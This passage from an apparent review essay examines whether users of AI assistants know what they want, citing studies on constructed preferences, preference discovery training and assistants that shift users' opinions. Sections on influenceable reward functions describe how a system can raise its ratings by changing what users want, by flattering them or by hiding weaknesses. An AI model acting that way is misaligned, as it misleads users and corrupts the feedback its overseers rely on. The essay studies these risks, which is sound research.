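Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help identify their preference. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and stays in with an excellent hand. She may want to win Bob's money and think that she probably has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. If an observer could read her reasoning and found that she had considered only the cards, that would suggest that she wanted the money. But the observer would still have to know which step in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

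People make such judgments about each other every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. They agree less in difficult cases. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problems were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Almost everyone would agree that a customer doesn't want to overpay for electricity, but people don't agree as widely on whether someone who values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12, depending on the question, should accept $5 for it.

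## Does a person asking an AI assistant already know what they want?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the question and chose the options. A user of an AI assistant writes their own request, usually before there are any options to choose between. Decoys and framing effects can only start when the assistant replies, perhaps with three drafts or a question such as "short and punchy, or longer and heartfelt?"

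Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked participants to list their objectives from memory, and the participants left out nearly half. This is the laboratory task most like writing a request, since an empty chat box gives a user no more help in remembering than those participants had.

Requests also combine firm requirements with details the user has not settled. If a user needs a script that runs on the office computer by five o'clock, no anchor or wording will make them prefer one that crashes. But they may have no view on how the script should be organized until they have to read it. The findings on constructed preferences apply well to how the script is organized, but hardly at all to whether it runs.

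### One request, taken apart

Suppose the user tries again with more detail: "Write a speech for my sister's wedding on Saturday. Three minutes at most, warm but not soppy, in a file I can open on my phone."

| Part of what the user wants | Example | What brings it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | At most three minutes, in a file that opens on a phone | Reading the request |
| Held but not stated | No mention of the groom's first marriage | A question |
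| Recognized on sight | What "warm but not soppy" sounds like | A draft |
| Revised | The camping story, which the user drops on hearing that a bridesmaid plans to tell it | New information or second thoughts |

The user asked for "warm but not soppy", but those words give very little indication of which drafts the user would accept. The user might reject one draft as soppy and another as cold without having been able to say beforehand where the line was.

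Adding a detail to a request also differs from changing one. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant. If they add that they are vegan, they reveal something that was already true, but if they switch from New York to Brooklyn, they revise the request.

Asking "Is there anything I should leave out?" would spare our user an awkward draft, because they know the answer as soon as they read the question. "How warm should it be?" is much less useful. The user may say they don't know, or they may make up an answer, as people without an opinion often do in surveys. A made-up answer is worse, because the assistant will treat it as an instruction. Two short openings, one tender and one dry, would give the user something to react to, although the reaction may depend on which two they saw.

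*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) measured how well language models could predict the changes users would ask for. It used 1,136 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, in which the user had asked for a change to a text, some code or another piece of work. Each model read the conversation up to that request and made five guesses. The best model predicted the change 47% of the time. It predicted 57% of the changes that added no new information, such as shortening a text or correcting an error, but only 18% of the changes that added some. For example, after the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, one user wanted to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it.

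That user presumably knew about the Monday meeting all along, so a user can already have a want that a model can't predict. Asking might have revealed it. A correct guess also doesn't show that the user already had the want, since a model can predict that someone will find a text too long even if that person hasn't seen it yet.

### A simulated user who has to find out

*DiscoverLLM*, which the first section introduced, is a method for training assistants to help when users can't yet say what they want. Kim and colleagues write *I*(*t*) for the set of wants that the user is aware of at turn *t*, and assume that this set never shrinks:

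*I*(0) ⊆ *I*(1) ⊆ … ⊆ *I*(*T*)

In a user's tree of wants for a poem, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which in turn leads to "includes a cat" and, on a separate branch, to "set indoors". Write *R*(*t*) for the wants directly below those the user has already discovered. These are the only ones the user can discover next:

*I*(*t* + 1) = *I*(*t*) ∪ {wants in *R*(*t*) that the assistant's reply asks about or satisfies}

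A user who would want a poem about a cat, but so far knows only that it should be about an animal, can't ask for a cat. If the assistant writes a poem about a dog, the user may realize that they want the poem to be about a pet and say, "maybe another type of pet?" Asking "what type of pet?" doesn't help, because the user doesn't know. Suggesting a cat, or writing a poem about one, does reveal the want. Several near misses can also make a want clearer, first bringing it to an "emerging" state in which the user can hint at it but not name it.

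During training, the assistant earns a point for each newly discovered want and loses up to one point for a long reply:

reward = |*I*(*t* + 1)| − |*I*(*t*)| − min(*λ* × max(0, length − *τ*), 1)

The length is in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. In most of the training, *λ* was 0.001 and *τ* was 250. A reply of 750 tokens that uncovers two wants scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The penalty never exceeds one point, so a reply of 1,500 tokens that uncovers one want scores 1 − 1 = 0. Because of this cap, the assistant always gains more from uncovering two wants than from keeping its reply short.

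Kim and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, and tested them in five-turn conversations with simulated users. They compared the trained models with the originals, with the originals under instructions to help users discover their wants, and with CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions. These are the percentages of hidden wants that the users discovered, leaving out wants that every model uncovered or that none did:

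| Model and task | Original | With instructions | CollabLLM | Best *DiscoverLLM* version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 48.9 |

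The training helped in five of the six comparisons. The assistant produced a finished piece at the end of each conversation, but even the best versions met fewer than 40% of the users' most specific wants.

With instructions, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and it did worse than with no instructions. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions. A fairer test is whether the training does harm when users know what they want. The researchers also tested their assistant with CollabLLM's simulator, in which the user has a finished article in mind from the start. Their assistant's documents came closer to those articles than CollabLLM's did, so learning to offer options didn't seem to make it worse at following a fixed goal.

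The study with 75 people gave a less decisive result. Each participant wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants and rated the experience out of ten. With the *DiscoverLLM* assistant, 84% gave at least an 8, compared with 80% for the original Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, each had 25 people, and the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants using the *DiscoverLLM* assistant also spent less time with it and were satisfied earlier. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

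The model assumes that users have latent wants to find and that they never abandon one. Kim and colleagues tested the second assumption on the 75 conversations by having a language model flag possible reversals, which they then checked by hand. They confirmed a reversal in only four conversations. In one, a user who had asked for free verse later wanted rhyme. The flagging may have missed some reversals, and the participants, who were paid to do a set task in about 15 minutes, had little time to change their minds.

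Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, built a later simulator that models the users in 89 recorded sessions of programmers working with coding assistants. These simulated users can give up things they wanted, because each want has conditions under which the user raises or drops it. For example, a programmer might ask for a test only after a feature is working, or abandon an approach after learning a new fact.

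### Asking for something you haven't pictured

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* why requests leave so much open. Most software shows users what they can do, so designers have mostly assumed that people arrive with an intention. But a language model accepts any request, and the user has to imagine the result before asking for it. The *gulf of envisioning* in the title is the distance between a user's first idea and a request that would produce a good result.

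One of their examples is close to ours. Someone types "Write a toast for Taylor" when they could have asked for a heartwarming, five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a joke and good wishes for the golf course. They identify three gaps that make the longer request hard to write:

- The *capability gap* is not knowing how to turn the goal into a task for the model. Someone who wants two pages cut to one may not have decided what matters enough to keep.
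- The *instruction gap* is not knowing how to word the request.
- The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect from the result, which makes it hard to judge.

A user who knows exactly what they want can still face the instruction gap. The intentionality gap is more closely related to constructed preferences. Writing a toast by hand involves dozens of decisions, and the writer ends up with a view on each. A user who receives a toast in ten seconds has skipped those decisions and may be unable to say whether it could be better. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people tend to fixate on the first version they see, and expect this to be worse for those who began with the vaguest idea.

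Their account draws on earlier psychology and an analysis of three interfaces, so it doesn't show how many users face these gaps. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists the gulf as a core challenge. *PersonaForge* (2026), which draws on recorded coding sessions, traces of computer use and a company's own logs, also reports that users rarely specify a request completely at the start, and that they add constraints and revise it as the assistant works.

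### Criteria that change during grading

Even professionals trying to define a good answer can change their definition as they read answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people experienced in building products on language models. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. The participants had to decide what counted as a good output, grade some examples, and arrive at a set of automatic checks.

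Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "It's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues called this pattern *criteria drift*.

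One participant twice marked an output as failing only to be consistent with earlier grades. Buyers in Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments similarly kept their later prices in line with an arbitrary first price.

The study was small, and the participants were mostly grading a task the researchers had supplied, using a model that is now very old. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that subject experts and ordinary users also changed their criteria once they saw outputs. The paper does not establish whether their standards had drifted or they were just responding to those particular outputs.

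The answer probably differs for the two kinds of change. Someone who bans hashtags after seeing one may never have wanted them, but didn't say so because they didn't foresee the mistake. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" after seeing what the model can do has changed their standard. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies that use language models as judges, includes a question about whether the researchers changed their criteria during the study.

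### How often do real users revise?

Estimates run from about 3% to 86%, mostly because researchers count different things. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found the highest figure, with users building on earlier exchanges to refine their work in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations. But the sample contained only conversations with several exchanges, and users can build on earlier work without changing their minds, for example by asking for a second chapter after a good first one.

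Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat. New requests made up 40% of the messages, and 27% were second attempts with feedback, in which the user refined the request, clarified it or reacted to the reply. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were such attempts. Kikuta applied a stricter test to a later version of WildChat and found a clear request to edit a piece of work in 19% of 97,965 conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that WildChat is heavily skewed towards skilled, frequent users, so neither study's figures describe people in general.

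The lowest figure comes from *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,058 people to do tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models, and to write private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Only 2.9% of the users' messages retried or revised an earlier task, while 57% extended or deepened it. Some of those extensions would probably have counted as second attempts in the WildChat study. The models were also newer, so they may have given users less to correct.

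People's messages left out much of what was in their private notes. The notes contained 1,000 expressions of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. One person asked a seemingly ordinary travel question, but their notes showed that they were anxious and had little experience of traveling abroad. They found the assistant's standard checklist generic and felt that it ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message just asked for a structured breakdown.

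Some dissatisfied users don't ask for changes. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use language models heavily at work, and seven of them often corrected the output by hand instead of asking the model to. One was afraid that asking would ruin the 90% that was already right. Counting revision requests in chat logs therefore misses some replies that were not what the user wanted.

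Counts of revisions also include many cases where the assistant got something wrong and what the user wanted stayed the same. The best evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding assistants. The programmers pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the assistant, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. But when a language model classified the sessions, the most common type of user corrected details while keeping a stable goal. The model labeled the user a "mind changer" in only 4.6% of sessions in which the assistant wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of the others.

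These programmers work on public projects and had agreed to share their logs, so they may know what they want better than most users do. But other evidence also suggests that many corrections reflect the assistant's mistakes. *SWE-Together* (2026) replayed real coding sessions with simulated users and found that more capable assistants drew fewer corrections. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30% of conversations with a follow-up message, compared with 12% of those without one. Some failures may have happened because users couldn't say what they wanted, but the one case described in detail involved wrong facts and citations.

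### Routine and checkable requests

For many requests, users may already know what they want. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) classes 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, as computer and mathematical tasks. Many of these tasks have a result the user can check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct.

That 35% doesn't measure how many requests had a settled target. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 12% of requests were for debugging and nearly 13% were for routine operations in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Success at either is usually easy to recognize. But the most common specific request, at 18%, was for help understanding code, and a good explanation depends on what the reader finds clear. The programmers were also often particular about how the assistant did its work, even when they could have tested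 whether the code ran.

People's requests are also less repetitive than the word "routine" suggests. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, though Anthropic attributes part of the drop to programmers moving to another of its services.

A stronger argument for settled wants is that users seem to have steady tastes across conversations. Jin, Xu and colleagues had a model summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their histories. Between 84% and 89% had a clear preference on each of four questions, such as whether they liked formal or casual replies and short or full ones. A model asked to find preferences may find too many, and a general liking for formal replies doesn't determine how a wedding speech should sound. But it gives the assistant a reasonable first guess about tone when the user hasn't specified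 one.

People may also need little effort to settle an unformed want. About half of the edit requests in Kikuta's collection contained a single requirement, and the median request in the test set was 41 characters long. Typical examples were "remove comments" and "no bullet point". These users may not have thought about comments or bullet points beforehand, but they could say what they wanted once they saw the reply.

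None of these datasets shows how often users already know what they want when they make a request, and sorting requests by topic wouldn't reveal it. A request to fix a bug may leave open how much of the surrounding code to rewrite, while a request for a speech may include a firm time limit. To estimate the share, researchers would have to break each request into its conditions and ask the user about each one before the assistant replied.

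## What if the assistant's answers shape the want it is scored on?

An assistant's reply can change what users want, which is another reason to ask them what they want before it replies. If our user works out what a good wedding speech is by reading the assistant's drafts, and then rates those drafts, a high rating may reflect the assistant's influence on the user's standards as well as its help.

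Suppose a user asks an assistant for a wedding speech and at first gives warmth and humor equal weight. The assistant writes warm speeches more easily than funny ones. Its draft scores 8 for warmth and 4 for humor, so the user rates it 6 overall. For the next hour the user asks for small changes, and every new version is as warm as the last and no funnier. By the end, the user thinks wedding speeches ought to be warm and gives warmth 90% of the weight.

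| | Warmth | Humor | Rating at the start | Rating an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's draft | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| A rival's draft, which the user never sees | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The assistant's rating has risen by 1.6 points, although its speech is no better. The user would have preferred the rival's draft at the start but would now prefer the assistant's. If the assistant had been better at jokes, the user might have ended up just as pleased with a funny speech. None of this shows in the ratings, because the user applies the new standard consistently, much as people in the coherent arbitrariness experiments priced things sensibly after an arbitrary start. *DiscoverLLM*'s simulated users can't expose the problem either, because their wants already exist at the start.

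The user has arguably gained something, since they like the speech more than they did. But the guests will hear the same speech.

### What drafts and suggestions do to people

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied an assistant that nobody had set up to favor a side. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use a chatbot however they liked. About half of those 55 used it only lightly or not at all. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote without AI.

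The 68.9% isn't a clean measure of the chatbot's effect, because the heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more likely to do that. The satisfaction result is more useful here, because a tester who asked only about satisfaction would have missed the loss of voice. The writers' satisfaction doesn't mean their wants had changed, since they may just have been glad to finish.

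The researchers also had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did, and they all pushed the essays in a similar direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. A grammar edit changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which is more hopeful. No user accepted or refused these edits, so they are evidence of what assistants tend to offer but not of what people come to want.

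Evidence that suggestions change opinions comes from assistants that researchers slanted on purpose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an assistant that favored one side. Both their text and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's opinion. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), more than 1,500 people took part. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to agree with it in their writing, and most participants did not notice the bias.

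In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by analyzing 1,291 writing sessions in which a positive or a critical assistant suggested text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. On average, people took 31% of their essay from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so much time judging suggestions. With the critical assistant, 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text concerned addiction and distraction.

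People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of covering it, or 1.65 times when counting only words they had typed themselves. These ratios probably overstate the influence, because the assistant responded to what people had already written, so someone already about to write about addiction would also see more suggestions about it. The difference between the groups is better evidence of influence, since the researchers decided which side each assistant took.

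Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said the suggestions hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some. Even writers who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes took up its topic to argue against it. Writers could reject any suggestion, but they didn't choose which ones appeared. The researchers conclude that people began judging whether they agreed with the suggestions instead of working out what they thought themselves.

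Recommendations can also change which options people select. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants picked character traits for men and women, first alone and then with an AI recommender. Some recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes and others went against them, and people's picks shifted in the direction of the recommendations. The effect was very large (partial *η*² = 0.60, meaning that it accounted for 60% of the variation not explained by other effects).

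In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed, and in 0.3% when it agreed. But the task has a correct answer in a way that liking a funny speech does not, so people may have switched because they thought the AI knew better.

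### Does the influence last?

There is much less evidence on how long these effects last. When AIhub reported on the social media experiment, the researchers were still investigating how long the change in opinion lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a mock medical task with advice from a biased AI system and kept making its errors after the advice stopped. This task also had correct answers.

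In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. For five days, 992 participants had a daily conversation of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot about relationships. One version had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long questionnaire. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalization. So a rating on the fifth day may not be comparable with one on the first, even if the assistant hasn't changed. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from filling in the same survey each day.

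The most direct evidence of regret comes from real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

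The tool mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who click on ratings may be unusual. Even so, these users' approval, which developers collect, sometimes contradicted their later judgment.

Studies of deliberate persuasion measure how far an AI can change someone's views when that is its purpose. Akbulut and colleagues describe one from 2025, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used chatbots to change people's political views. Tailoring the arguments to each person helped only a little compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. The wedding example is different because nobody in it is trying to persuade the user.

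### Whose judgment should count?

If a user's wants change during a conversation, the developer has to decide which of them the assistant should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this question mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. They then let the reward function vary with *θ*, the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

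Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Ordinary Bob scores each showing at −100. But one showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. To keep the sums simple, suppose that leaving Bob alone always scores zero. Write *R*(*a*(*t*), *θ*) for the score that Bob in state *θ* gives to the action at step *t*, and *H* for the number of steps. The total for showing him conspiracies at every step then depends on which Bob does the scoring:

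| Whose judgment counts | The total to maximize | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | Sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), *θ*(0)) | −100 | −200 | −500 |
| Bob at each moment | Sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), *θ*(*t*)) | −100 | 0 | 300 |
| Bob at the end | Sum of *R*(*a*(*t*), *θ*(*H*)) | 100 | 200 | 500 |

A system that optimizes for Bob's initial preferences never shows him conspiracies, while one that optimizes for his final preferences always does. A system that optimizes for his preferences at each moment leaves him alone if it has only one step, but with three or more steps it scores higher by upsetting him once and pleasing him afterwards.

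The initial judgment looks best here, but only because Bob starts out sensible. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a patient with unhealthy habits of thought could keep encouraging them for the same reason. Serving the initial want can also destroy it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant pushes him into poetry, he comes to hate it, and the assistant keeps pushing because the earlier Derek would have approved.

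Judging the system moment by moment rewards it for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that influencing someone is the best policy over a long enough period if it leads to a higher average score than leaving them alone. Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets attention immediately but later loses the user's trust.

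Scoring by the person's final judgment leaves out any objection they had along the way. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF resembles this approach, because people rate a reply after reading it, so a model can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding a weakness. A rating at the end of our user's hour with the assistant has the same flaw.

The mathematics doesn't determine which judgment is right. Suppose Bob's system offers piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves the rest. The numbers could be the same in both cases, yet many people would now agree with the later Bob's judgment.

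Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. That protects Bob, but it often forbids the system from doing anything. It is too permissive for the wedding speech, where it allows both drafts because the user would prefer either one to no speech, whatever they have come to think about warmth.

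### Governing the path

Kanwal and Tran respond by judging the whole path a person's preferences take. Their "constructive alignment" would have an assistant improve the person's well-being over time, within five limits:

- It should not set the person's urges, goals and values against one another.
- The person, looking back, should not reject how things went.
- It should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast, compared with some baseline such as no assistant or a human tutor.
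- It should not worsen factual errors that affect what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

One limit isn't enough. Bob would look back and approve of having become a conspiracy theorist, so only the limits on false beliefs and on the amount of change would protect him. The wedding example is harder, because the user has no false beliefs about speeches, feels no inner conflict and is happy with the result. The assistant could have kept their options open by writing a funny draft too. The only other objection is that it changed them too much, and that depends on the baseline, which is what they would have wanted without the assistant. They might have copied a warm speech from a website, or asked a brother who tells jokes. Nobody can observe what this user would have come to want. With many users, researchers can estimate the average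 change by giving some of them no assistant, as in the social media experiments.

Someone also has to choose the baseline and decide how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran leave these choices open. They acknowledge that their limits are only one possible set, and that judging which changes are improvements requires moral commitments beyond the framework. In practice, the developer would probably make these decisions.

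That leaves room for paternalism. Kanwal and Tran define well-being to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and say that addiction or discrimination may call for intervention rather than restraint. Few people would object if an assistant declined to feed a gambling habit, but the same reasoning would allow a developer to decide that a user's taste in jokes is a distortion and gradually correct it. The framework doesn't recommend this, and its limit on influence counts against it, but a developer who sets a loose limit could do it and still comply.

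Sharma and colleagues take the less paternalistic view that each person has to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment, even kindly, risks doing harm. A developer who agreed could restrict how an assistant influences people without choosing what they should come to value. Kanwal and Tran's limits on false beliefs and lost options mostly work this way, but the pursuit of flourishing doesn't.

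### Teachers, editors and shop assistants

People often shape each other's wants without wronging anyone. A teacher gets a class to enjoy poetry, an editor convinces an author to cut the first chapter, and a shop assistant brings out a coat the customer would never have tried on. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. An assistant that never affected what users wanted would be of little use to someone who arrives without a clear idea of what they want.

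This is a good reply to the charge that all such influence is manipulation, but it is less useful to a tester. The pupils' enthusiasm for poetry doesn't show that poetry was a better choice than music, because they might have become just as keen on music. Similarly, even when an assistant influences a user harmlessly, the user's rating may be weak evidence of whether it served them better than a rival would have.

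An AI assistant can also influence many more people than a shop assistant can, since millions may use the same one. A customer who distrusts one shop assistant can ask another with different taste, but switching AI assistants may not help. The three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, from three different companies, shifted the essays in the same direction.

One condition for acceptable influence is disclosure. Sharma and colleagues note that people may reasonably defer to an assistant, but that the risk of harm grows when they do so without informed consent. Our user's assistant could mention that it tends to write warm speeches, which may change how the user behaves. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an autocomplete assistant when researchers presented it as having values. But people who rely on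 an assistant less don't necessarily judge it more accurately, and a user put on guard might reject a warm speech they would have liked.

A second condition is that the user has real alternatives. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering several options and showing how each would change the text. If a suggestion might redirect the writer, they would also move it away from the cursor, perhaps to a sidebar. The options need to be similar in quality. If the assistant puts a polished warm draft next to a clumsy funny one, the user will sensibly pick the warm one without finding out whether they would have enjoyed a good funny speech.

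The third condition is that the person later endorses the want. This would rule out the cases where people regretted sending messages in someone else's voice, but on its own it would also allow what happened to Bob. Endorsement counts for more when the person knows how they came to have the want and has seen the alternative they passed up. If our user learns that the assistant leans towards warmth, reads the rival's draft a week later and still prefers the warm speech, they have little reason to object.

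## What should a test of an assistant use as the user's target?

A tester can rarely wait a week to find out whether our user still prefers the warm speech. Most tests of AI assistants avoid the wait by giving a simulated user a definite goal before the conversation starts. The grader knows this goal and scores the assistant against it.

### Conversations written backwards

Tack and colleagues tested how well assistants cope with users who add details, correct them or move on to another task. Writing and grading such conversations by hand is expensive, so they took problems with known answers and built a conversation leading up to each one. A language model split the problem into a task and its details. It then invented wrong details for the user to give first and correct later, and other tasks for the user to finish before the real one. For example, a user who needs to book a table in Brooklyn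 might start by searching for restaurants in New York. By the last turn the user has stated the original problem in full, so the original answer key still works.

In the main test, each conversation contained two details revealed late, two corrections and two changes of task. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT 5.5, the strongest of the nine models when it received the whole problem at once:

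| Problems | All at once | Two details revealed late | Two details corrected | Two changes of task | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (200) | 99.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 80.5 |
| Database queries (100) | 80.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Search questions (100) | 65.0 | 46.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Software repairs (50) | 86.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |

In math, the corrections lowered GPT 5.5's score by only two points, while the changes of task lowered it by more than eleven. So most of the fall from 99.0% to 80.5% seems to come from carrying information between tasks, and little from users changing their minds. The other rows are less regular, and with so few problems, a difference of several points could be chance.

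Some scores of zero may reflect a limit on tool calls more than whether the model understood the user. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved between 56% and 84% of the software problems when they got them all at once, but none after six changes. Each model could make 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a program, and several, including GPT 5.1, used them all, mostly to search through files. Tack and colleagues set a limit of 200 calls for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because those models reached the limit more readily, and DeepSeek then solved 76% of the problems with or without the changes.

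Even the other losses are only partly failures to keep up with the user. When the researchers restated the user's full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with two changes of task rose from 65% to 75%. That is still below the 80% it scored without any changes, so it did somewhat worse even when it was given the right target.

This is a good test of whether an assistant can follow a user who changes their mind. But the researchers script the changes before the first turn, so nothing the assistant writes can give the user a new idea or alter what they end up wanting. Only the last reply counts, so an assistant gets no credit for a helpful list of restaurants in New York if it then gets the booking in Brooklyn wrong.

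### Hidden goals and reworded questions

In other tests, what the user wants stays the same and the assistant has to uncover it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) used 500 planning problems of five kinds, such as stacking blocks. A person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, but mention only the first of these. The model also received the steps the person expected the robot to take, which were based on mistaken beliefs about where things started. An answer was fully correct only if it named every goal and no others.

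None of the models asked a question unprompted. That is only weak evidence about ordinary conversations, since the prompt told them to name the goals. When the researchers told them to ask questions, the results were mixed. With one version of the prompt, Google's Gemma rose from 13% fully correct to 42% on the block problems. Qwen fell from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers.

The answers came from a DeepSeek model that simulated the user and knew the goals. Sometimes it listed the goals outright, which left nothing for the assistant to infer. At other times it added false information, such as saying that the list of goals already provided was complete. A tester who uses a simulated user therefore has to check its answers before blaming the assistant for a wrong guess. The design also assumes that the person could list all their goals if asked, which is reasonable for blocks but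 less so for the tone of a speech.

In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested models without using a correct answer. They reasoned that a model that understands what people want should give similar answers to different wordings of the same question, and different answers when the question itself changes. If our user asks how many words fit into a three-minute speech, the answer shouldn't depend on the phrasing, but it should change if the speech is five minutes long.

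They used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, and made 12 versions of each by changing a key fact. To reword a question, they had a language model translate it through several other languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models then answered each wording up to 25 times, giving nearly 1.8 million answers. The researchers split the variation in each model's answers into three shares:

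share due to intent + share due to wording + remaining share = 1

The remaining share is variation between answers to exactly the same prompt. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. But the larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so they had not learned to ignore wording differences.

A model can do well on this test and still be wrong. For example, Kunievsky and Evans note that a model trained only on economic data from 2020 might answer questions about 2023 consistently but with outdated figures. They also acknowledge that some rewordings may have changed a question's framing or assumptions, though human checkers found that the meaning mostly survived. Such changes matter because a speaker's wording can carry information, as McKenzie and colleagues argued about survival rates. An assistant that answers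 "Can I get away with five minutes?" differently from "Is five minutes all right?" may be responding to something real about the user.

### Why testers want a fixed target

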